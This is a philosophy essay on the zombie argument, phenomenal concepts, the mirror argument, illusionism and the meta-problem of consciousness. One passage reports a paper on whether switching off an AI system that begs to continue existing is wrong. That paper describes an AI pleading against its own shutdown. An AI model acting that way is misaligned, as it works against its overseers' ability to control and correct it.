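Some physicalists reject the zombie argument's first premise. They think a zombie seems conceivable only because people have not thought through what a physical duplicate would be like. Carroll, in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, warns against picturing a zombie as an unemotional alien from *Star Trek*, because a zombie would weep over a broken heart, giggle with puppies and describe its feelings in detail.

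Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, explains how functionalists can turn this into an argument. If "pain" means a state with a certain causal role, a burnt zombie is in pain because it has a state with that role, and denying that it is in pain is contradictory. *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies* similarly concludes that attempts to keep experience out of the description fail, and that the supposed zombie is a person. On this view Mary learns no new fact, though she may gain an ability, such as recognising red things by sight.

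The philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell used the case of the oracle to support this reply. If people would call their experiences physical on learning that the world is physical, then perhaps a purely physical world like ours could not lack experience. Chalmers answers that people would say this only because they already know from their own case that they have experiences. Someone who set that knowledge aside and considered only the physical description would have no reason to say it. His answer seems right. To show that zombies are inconceivable, physicalists would need an account of what pain does that leaves no further question about how it feels, and nobody has one.

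### Special concepts of experience

Other physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable and deny that they are possible. This was the most popular answer in the 2020 survey of philosophers. The difficulty is to explain why people can conceive of something impossible, and the usual explanation appeals to "phenomenal concepts", the concepts people use to think about how their experiences feel. Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, set out reasoning that goes roughly like this:

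1. People can think about an experience directly while having it, as in "it feels like *this*".
2. The concept they use has no logical connection with any physical or functional concept.
3. So a person can accept any physical description, however complete, and still think without contradiction that *this* might be missing.
4. They could think so even if *this* were in fact a state of the brain.
5. So the conceivability of zombies does not show that experience is non-physical.

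Mary's case works the same way. In her room she read about the brain state people are in when they see red. She had never been in it, so she could not think of it as *this*. When she left the room and saw red, she gained a new way to think about a state she had already studied.

Philosophers disagree about what makes these concepts special. Brian Loar compared them with the ability to recognise a kind of cactus on sight without knowing any botany. Others compare them with "now", since a person could know the whole history of the world and still not know what time it is. Chalmers objects that this second comparison understates what Mary learns. An outsider who knows the complete history is not missing anything when Mary does not know the time, but an outsider who knew every physical fact and had never seen red would not know what Mary's experience is like.

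Balog prefers an account on which an experience is part of a thought about it, much as a word is part of a sentence that quotes it. Chalmers combines a similar account with dualism. Balog uses her account to explain why pain differs from water. People identify water through what it does and how it looks, so once they know how H₂O behaves, it makes no sense to suggest that water merely accompanies H₂O. But a person thinks about their current pain by having it, without describing it as the cause of anything, so information about causes never seems to bear on the pain. The suggestion that pain merely accompanies a brain state therefore makes sense, even if it is false.

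| | Are zombies conceivable? | Are they possible? | What does Mary gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders of the zombie argument | Yes | Yes | Knowledge of a non-physical fact |
| Physicalists who say that zombies make no sense | No | No | At most a new ability |
| Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts | Yes | No | A new way to think about a physical fact |

Carruthers and Veillet present the phenomenal concept strategy as a defence against arguments like the zombie argument. The strategy does not show that pain is a brain state, so physicalists need a separate reason to believe their view, such as the causal argument.

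### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can meet both of the physicalist's requirements. The concepts must explain why experience seems to escape physical explanation, and physical facts must explain the concepts. Let P be a complete physical description of the world, and let C be the claim that people have concepts with the feature meant to meet the first requirement.

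1. If P without C is conceivable, physical facts do not explain why people have these concepts.
2. If P without C is not conceivable, the concepts do not explain what people know about their experiences.
3. Therefore, either physical facts do not explain the concepts or the concepts do not explain what people know.

Suppose the special feature is that people are directly acquainted with their pains. A zombie has no pains to be acquainted with, so people can conceive of a physical duplicate that lacks the feature. Acquaintance is then as hard to explain physically as pain itself.

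If the feature is instead only a lack of logical connections with physical concepts, a zombie's concepts could have it too. Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary leaving her own black-and-white room. She becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But she does not learn what red is like, because for her it is not like anything. If Mary and Zombie Mary have the same kind of concept and only Mary gains this knowledge, the concept does not explain the knowledge.

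Carruthers and Veillet reply that Zombie Mary learns just as much as Mary, but about something else. They compare the two with a person on Earth and his twin on an imagined planet where the lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Both say "water is refreshing", and both are right about their own liquid. Similarly, a zombie that says "I am conscious" is referring to whatever physical state prompts the remark, and it is in that state. Chalmers finds this implausible. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether consciousness exists, and thinks the one who denies it is right.

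Carruthers and Veillet also ask what Zombie Chalmers would think. He too would find it conceivable that a physical duplicate of him lacked *this*, and he would argue that physics cannot explain it. He has no experiences that could explain why he thinks so, but his isolated concepts can. Carruthers and Veillet infer that such concepts also explain why the real Chalmers finds zombies conceivable.

This explains well why people find experience mysterious, but it works equally well for a creature that feels nothing. Physicalists who use the strategy believe that Mary learns something true about a real feeling, but Chalmers objects that explaining her beliefs does not explain her knowledge. Carruthers and Veillet reply that they never intended to explain experience itself. Murillo-Lara adds that zombies lack a kind of mental state that people have, so if sharing people's knowledge requires having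 all their psychological attributes, zombies could not share it. These replies defend the strategy only by giving up any attempt to explain experience.

Balog accepts both of the dilemma's unwelcome conclusions. If we describe phenomenal concepts in physical terms, physical facts explain them, but the concepts do not explain what Mary knows. If we describe them in terms of how experiences feel, they explain what Mary knows, but physical facts do not explain them. Balog says these could still be two descriptions of the same concepts. The gap between the descriptions is another case of the original gap between brain and feeling, and it has the same explanation.

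Chalmers thinks that this reply gives physicalists no new support, because it relies on the claim that a gap in explanation need not be a gap in reality, which he disputes. Balog answers that he relies on the opposite claim. She calls the result a stalemate and thinks that only comparing the overall simplicity and explanatory strength of the two views could break it. If so, causation becomes important again, because physicalists can say that their view explains how pain affects behaviour without adding anything to physics, although an epiphenomenalist will not count that as an advantage.

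### The mirror argument

The zombie argument moves from what people can conceive to what is possible, and physicalists can make the same move. In his paper on physics and consciousness, Carroll argues as follows:

1. Physicalist consciousness is conceivable.
2. Conceivability implies possibility.
3. If physicalist consciousness is possible, zombies are impossible.
4. Therefore, zombies are impossible.

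The third premise looks odd, because the possibility of one thing does not usually rule out another. Frankish explains it in an earlier and more careful version of the argument. He defines an "anti-zombie" as a physical duplicate of a person that has all the same experiences but no non-physical properties. If a world of anti-zombies is possible, then its physical facts are enough for experience. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must be enough here too, and in every other world that has them. A zombie world is therefore impossible.

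The zombie argument and the anti-zombie argument cannot both be sound. At least one of three claims must be false: that zombies are conceivable, that anti-zombies are conceivable, or that whatever is conceivable is possible. Someone who defends the zombie argument must therefore find a contradiction in the idea of an anti-zombie. Showing that purely physical pain is hard to imagine is not enough. Frankish points out that it is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone does not rule out either.

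Chalmers has answered a similar argument by saying that zombies are conceivable and conceivability implies possibility, so the physicalist alternative cannot really be conceivable. Frankish replies that a physicalist can use the same reasoning in reverse. A separate proof that physicalism is false would decide between them, but it would also make the zombie argument unnecessary.

The mirror argument does not establish physicalism. Carroll doubts that either argument will persuade people who are satisfied with the opposing view. His version is also easier to resist than Frankish's, because he treats "conscious" as a useful label for creatures that act and talk as people do, so a dualist can reply that Carroll has conceived only of the behaviour. Frankish avoids this objection by defining phenomenal properties as whatever people attend to when they introspect, which leaves open whether they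 are physical. The mirror argument does show that the zombie argument is not a reason to reject physicalism unless something is wrong with anti-zombies. Frankish thinks the natural conclusion is that conceivability does not guarantee possibility, as physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts also believe.

### Weak emergence

Carroll himself thinks that consciousness is weakly emergent, meaning that it is a higher-level pattern that follows from the lower-level facts and laws, even though nobody can work out the details. He thinks conscious states are real in the same way as tables and living things, which exist even though the equations of particle physics have no terms for them. If we know that a woman is conscious of being watched, we can roughly predict her behaviour without knowing anything about her neurons. Carroll concludes that such states are not illusions and have causal roles.

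A falling barometer helps people predict storms but doesn't cause them, so being useful for prediction isn't enough to make something a cause. Carroll also needs to claim that the woman's awareness is nothing over and above the activity in her brain that changes what she does. He prefers to say that certain brain states "correspond" to conscious states, because the two descriptions use different vocabularies and people could talk about consciousness before they knew about neurons. But many dualists also think that the two correspond, because a law of nature links them. Weak emergence requires the correspondence to hold without any such law. Nobody can yet see why it would, so physicalists need to explain this gap, either by appealing to phenomenal concepts or in some other way.

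### Acting because it hurts

If pain is a brain state or is realised by one, it helps make a burnt person keep their hand away from the stove and say "that hurts". This leaves open whether pain has these effects because of how it feels.

If the identity theory identifies properties and not just events, it implies that the hurting of a pain is the property of the brain that leads to the person's words about it. The hurting then has a causal role, unlike the meaning of the soprano's word.

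If the hurting is the neural property, it has the same effects whether we describe it as a feeling or as neural activity. The neurons may still seem to be the only cause, because physiologists can trace a path from neurons to the tongue and nobody can trace one from a feeling. But as Balog points out, whether one fact visibly explains another can depend on how we describe them. For example, a cook can know that a stove burnt someone because it was hot without knowing what a molecule is.

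Functionalists who say that feeling pain just is being in a state with a certain causal role can also say that people act because of how pain feels. This explanation risks being uninformative. If pain is by definition a state that makes people complain, saying that it made someone complain is like saying that a pill sent them to sleep because it had the power to cause sleep. Functionalists can reply that pain has many other effects that are part of its role, such as seizing attention, disrupting concentration and leaving a memory of what caused the injury.

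The inverted experiences Kim describes are a harder problem. If they are possible, a feeling is not the same thing as a functional role, although it might still be a physical property of the brain state that plays the role. Even then, a different feeling in the same role would have led to the same words, so what a person says would not depend on which feeling they have.

Identity theorists who say that people act because of how pain feels must accept that attending to a pain does not reveal everything about it. On Balog's account, the burning feeling is present in the thought of someone who attends to it, but the thought does not present the feeling as physical, so introspection can miss facts about the feeling. Dualists who believe that introspection reveals the whole nature of pain will answer that pain is not neural, because introspection reveals nothing about neurons. Illusionists agree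 that nothing in the brain has the special properties that introspection seems to reveal, and conclude that those properties, like caloric, do not exist.

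## Whether the appearance of experience is an illusion

Keith Frankish, who gave illusionism its name, says that illusionists reject a theory of what suffering is but accept that suffering exists. Many people, however, take illusionism to be the claim that nobody is ever in pain. The philosopher Galen Strawson, quoted in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish 2024), calls the view "the Denial" and writes that "there is no suffering if the Denial is true".

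### What illusionists deny and what they keep

Frankish imagines someone punching him on the nose. He would enter a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call "pain". It would seize his attention, disturb his thoughts and make him want relief. He accepts that all of this is real. Daniel Dennett, the best-known illusionist, similarly wrote that "of course, consciousness exists; it just isn't what most people think it is".

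Illusionists deny that pain has a phenomenal property, meaning a felt awfulness that is distinct from all the person's reactions and that only that person can know. On their view, a complete account of what pain does would leave nothing out. Frankish compares this position to that of Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, distinguishes this "strong" illusionism from a weaker view that many physicalists hold. Weak illusionists think that pain has a real felt quality, but that introspection makes this quality seem private, indescribable and independent of what the pain does. Strong illusionists think that pain has no felt quality, physical or non-physical, and that it has only physical properties that cause people to believe in one. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion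 of conscious experience*, also defines illusionism in the strong sense, as the thesis that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not.

| | Is there a state that injuries cause and that people call "pain"? | Does it have a felt quality? | Is that quality private, indescribable and independent of what the state does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualists | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| Weak illusionists | Yes | Yes | No |
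| Strong illusionists | Yes | No | There is no such quality |

Frankish doubts that the weak view is stable. He asks what is left of a felt quality that is not private, indescribable or independent of its effects, beyond a physical property that people mistake for something more. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, makes the opposite complaint, that illusionists inflate the idea of consciousness by building in a dubious property, such as irreducibility, and then deny that the inflated thing exists. The complaint has some force against Frankish's 2024 paper, which defines phenomenal properties as "irreducibly subjective". An identity theorist can agree that nothing is irreducibly subjective and still think that burns have a felt quality. Frankish's 2016 version avoids the complaint by denying felt qualities of every kind, but that makes it harder to believe.

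Illusionists also have to explain why people believe in felt qualities. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares a conscious brain state to an oddly shaped object that looks like an impossible solid triangle from exactly one angle. Introspection would be that angle. Frankish suggests that an injury causes a great many changes in attention, motivation and emotion, and that other brain systems monitor these changes and produce a simplified model of them. In his view, the person then mistakes this model for a simple awfulness. Learning this would not make the awfulness seem to go away, just as measuring the lines in a visual illusion does not change how they look.

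### From closure to a debunking argument

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, describe how causal closure can lead to this view. In their example, a future neuroscientist measures the complete brain state of someone looking at a red rose and predicts, using only that state and the laws of physics, that the person's vocal cords will produce the words "I am experiencing the beautiful redness of red". The prediction involves neurons and muscles but no felt redness. If it is correct, the person would have said the same thing whether or not there was a non-physical redness to report.

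Bekkers and Ciaunica set out this argument to reject it. Their paper is about whether it would be wrong to switch off an AI system that begs to continue existing. They think it would not be, because they hold that experience is fundamental and that only living things, which continually produce and maintain themselves, are subjects of it. In their view, even a perfect simulation of a rainstorm is not wet, and to argue from closure is to confuse predicting what people say with explaining what they feel.

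This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the prediction explains the feeling, but illusionists use the prediction to explain the belief that we have the feeling. The same neuroscientist could in principle predict, without mentioning any felt quality, that Bekkers and Ciaunica would write their reply. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that denying such qualities is coherent, but they assume from the start that experience is real and irreducible, so they do not answer the illusionist's question of why anyone should trust that assumption.

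In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) turned this question into a research programme. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem of consciousness. A solution has to be "topic-neutral", meaning that it does not mention consciousness but might describe neurons or computations. What people say and judge is a kind of behaviour, so scientists know in principle how to explain it.

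Illusionists have not yet explained why experience seems mysterious. Any intelligent system probably needs a model of its own states, but that alone would not make it find those states mysterious. People can represent their own belief that Canberra is in Australia without being puzzled about how a brain could have such a belief. Chalmers thinks something more must explain why pain and colour do seem puzzling.

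A solution might undermine people's beliefs about consciousness. Chalmers sets out the argument as follows:

1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore, people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. If weather balloons explain every reported sighting of alien spacecraft, the reports are no reason to believe in them. This does not prove that there are no alien spacecraft, and the argument about consciousness likewise does not prove illusionism. Illusionists add that when no evidence for something remains, it is reasonable to conclude that it does not exist.

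Rejecting closure does not necessarily block the argument. Chalmers points out that even if consciousness collapses the wave function, someone could still explain what people say by citing "something" that triggers the collapse, without saying that it is conscious.

### Tables and weather balloons

Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, thinks the argument depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing particles, light and neurons, without using the word "table". This would not debunk the belief, because some of those particles make up the table. For an explanation to be independent in a way that undermines a belief, the causes it describes must neither include nor constitute the thing believed in.

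The argument as it stands therefore does not refute the identity theory. If pain is the brain state that leads to the words "that hurts", a physical explanation of the words already refers to the pain under another name. Russellian monists can say something similar, because they think experience is the inner nature of the physical causes. Epiphenomenalists cannot, because they deny that pain is one of the causes.

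But illusionists can still use a form of the argument against identity theorists. A real weather balloon can cause a false belief in an alien spacecraft, and a real brain state might similarly cause a false belief in a felt quality. Whether people are wrong about a pain depends on what they believe when they attend to it. If they believe only that they are in a state that feels bad, a brain state could make their belief true, but if they believe that the state has a quality nothing physical could have, and physicalism is true, they are wrong. Tracing the causes of the belief will not by itself show which of these they believe.

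Chalmers admits that Yudkowsky's complaint about luck also applies, in a weaker form, to most other realists (people who think that phenomenal consciousness exists). Identity theorists can answer that the processes producing people's beliefs about experience could not have occurred without it. Chalmers thinks that other realists need to show why these processes are by their nature grounded in consciousness, and that nobody has done so yet.

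In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) doubts that work on the meta-problem will settle much. Each main position on the hard problem has its own account of why people report such a problem, and he thinks there is no way to decide which account is correct.

Frankish's second argument does not assume that felt qualities would have to be non-physical. When someone seems to move objects with their mind, the simplest explanation is that it is a trick, because the alternative would overturn a great deal of established science. Felt qualities also seem to resist physical explanation, and people can detect them only through introspection, so the simplest explanation is that introspection is misleading. This reasoning is sensible if people could be wrong about having felt qualities, but many realists think they could not be.

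### Whether seeming pain is already pain

A straight stick looks bent in water, but John Searle, whom Frankish quotes, argued that appearance and reality cannot differ in this way for consciousness. On his view, if it seems to someone that they are having a conscious experience, they are having one. Tallis, in *The Illusion of Illusionism*, makes the same point with toothache, and with someone who thinks they see a pink elephant. They may be wrong about the elephant, but not about having the experience of seeing one. Tallis concludes that illusions presuppose experiences, and that illusionists have therefore replaced the hard problem with a harder one.

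Illusionists answer that "seems" is ambiguous. If "the pain seems awful" means that the pain feels awful, Searle's claim is trivially true. But the sentence could also mean that the person's brain represents the pain as awful and disposes them to judge that it is. Such representations and judgements can be false, and illusionists hold that they need not feel like anything.

Chalmers thinks this makes illusionism coherent, and he gives an example from vision. People tend to think their visual experience is detailed across the whole scene in front of them, but it probably isn't. Their mistake can be a false judgement about the experience they are having, and doesn't require a second experience that contains the missing detail. Strong illusionists extend this explanation to all supposed experiences.

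Tallis also objects to Dennett's comparison between consciousness and the icons on a computer screen. The icons simplify the computer's workings for a conscious user, and he sees nothing in the brain that corresponds to the user. Frankish replies that no inner viewer is necessary, because once one brain system has represented a pain as awful, many simpler systems can respond by directing attention, forming memories and producing speech. This explains how a brain could be wrong about its own states without an inner viewer, but Frankish accepts that illusionists still have to explain why the mistake would seem so vivid.

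Chalmers's own objection is much simpler:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. Therefore, strong illusionism is false.

Frankish would reject the second premise, because he uses "pain" for whatever state a punch on the nose produces. Chalmers answers that, in the ordinary sense of the word, to feel pain is to experience it. Illusionists who accept that people feel pain in this sense still have to explain why brain processes come with the feeling, which is the problem they hoped to get rid of. Chalmers therefore thinks they should deny the first premise and say that people detect damage to their bodies and react badly to it but never feel pain. He considers this position coherent but obviously false.

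*How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that the objection fails because its defenders cannot show that its crucial premise has the kind of support they need. Illusionists add that their theory predicts people will find the premise obvious, but realists predict this too, so the prediction favours neither side. Chalmers says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds the premise obvious.

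Some realists say that people are directly acquainted with their pains, in a way that rules out error. Frankish replies that, even if they are, a person has to represent a pain in order to think or talk about it, and any representation could be mistaken. The person's statements and beliefs about the pain would therefore still not be certain. Realists who think that a pain is part of the belief about it will reject this separation of the pain from the belief. Neither side seems able to get further by argument alone. The illusionists' case would be considerably stronger if they had a detailed theory of how the illusion arises. Kammerer, an illusionist himself, thinks that such a theory should also explain why illusionism strikes people as absurd, and that this is not easy to do.

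### Whether most people see a problem

Chalmers's meta-problem presupposes that people find consciousness hard to explain. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey do. Chalmers assumes that other people have similar intuitions, or at least a tendency towards them, but he treats this as a question for experiments.

Chalmers describes earlier experiments from 2010, in which Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people were much more likely to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. Philosophers usually count both as conscious experiences, so they would expect people to treat them alike. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people have no single concept that covers both. Chalmers replies that "seeing red" can also mean detecting a colour, which a robot can do, whereas "feeling pain" more strongly suggests an experience.

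Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended this research across cultures and again concluded that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, tested the intuitions more directly and found over four studies that the intuition that experience cannot be reduced to physical processes is not widespread. However, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo reported in 2018 that people thought phenomena involving subjective experience would be relatively hard for science to explain. These findings are compatible, because someone can think that pain is harder to explain than digestion without thinking that pain is nonphysical.

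A person can be sure that a burn hurts without having an opinion about whether the pain is physical, so these results do not suggest that ordinary people doubt that they feel pain. They do bear on Frankish's suggestion that evolution may have built the illusion into the human brain. If few people think of experience as irreducible, that belief may owe more to philosophy than to introspection. The belief would then be easier to explain away, but illusionists would have less reason to say that everyone is under an illusion. Chalmers can reply that many people have the intuition but suppress it because they accept a scientific picture of the world. To test this, researchers would have to separate people's first reactions from their considered opinions.

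### Whether pain would still be bad

Kammerer argues in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* that illusionism creates a problem for ethics. According to Frankish, Kammerer imagines a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable. Piotr cannot move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten the pain and it has no lasting effect on him. The hour still seems terrible, apparently because of how it feels. Piotr's zombie twin goes through the same hour without the felt quality.

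Kammerer accepts that the twin's hour is bad too. But if the felt quality is what makes Piotr's hour bad, it would be an amazing coincidence if the twin's hour were exactly as bad without it. Illusionists think everyone who has been in pain was in the twin's position, so they may have to conclude that pain is less bad than people think, or bad for a different reason.

Frankish answers that people imagine the two cases differently. They imagine Piotr's hour by remembering their own worst pain, but they imagine the twin's as a short list of desires and judgements, which seems less terrible. If illusionism is true, the pain they remembered was itself a functional state, and anyone who could imagine the twin's state in full detail would be imagining the same thing.

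Frankish also reverses the example, so that Piotr has the felt quality of pain and none of the reactions. Piotr is not tense or afraid, his attention is free, he does not want relief, and he does not even believe that he is in pain. Frankish can't really imagine this, and he has no intuition that it would be worse than having all the reactions without the quality. He thinks pain is bad because it makes people helpless and anxious, takes over their attention and fills them with a desire for it to stop.

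Balog thinks that felt qualities are both real and physical. She objects that illusionists would have people think of themselves as unfeeling robots, which would undermine their belief in their own moral worth. Frankish replies that illusionists do not want people to stop talking about what their experiences are like, because such talk tracks something important, namely how things affect the speaker.

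Frankish is right that illusionism gives nobody a reason to take a burn less seriously. If it is true, people's judgements about how bad pain is have always been about a functional state. It is less clear that his account explains why pain is bad. A desperate wish for relief is unpleasant, but people normally think that they want relief because the pain is bad, not the other way round. Frankish only sketches an answer, in which the badness lies in the whole set of reactions. Anyone who thinks that people want relief from how the pain feels will agree with Strawson that Frankish has left out the suffering.
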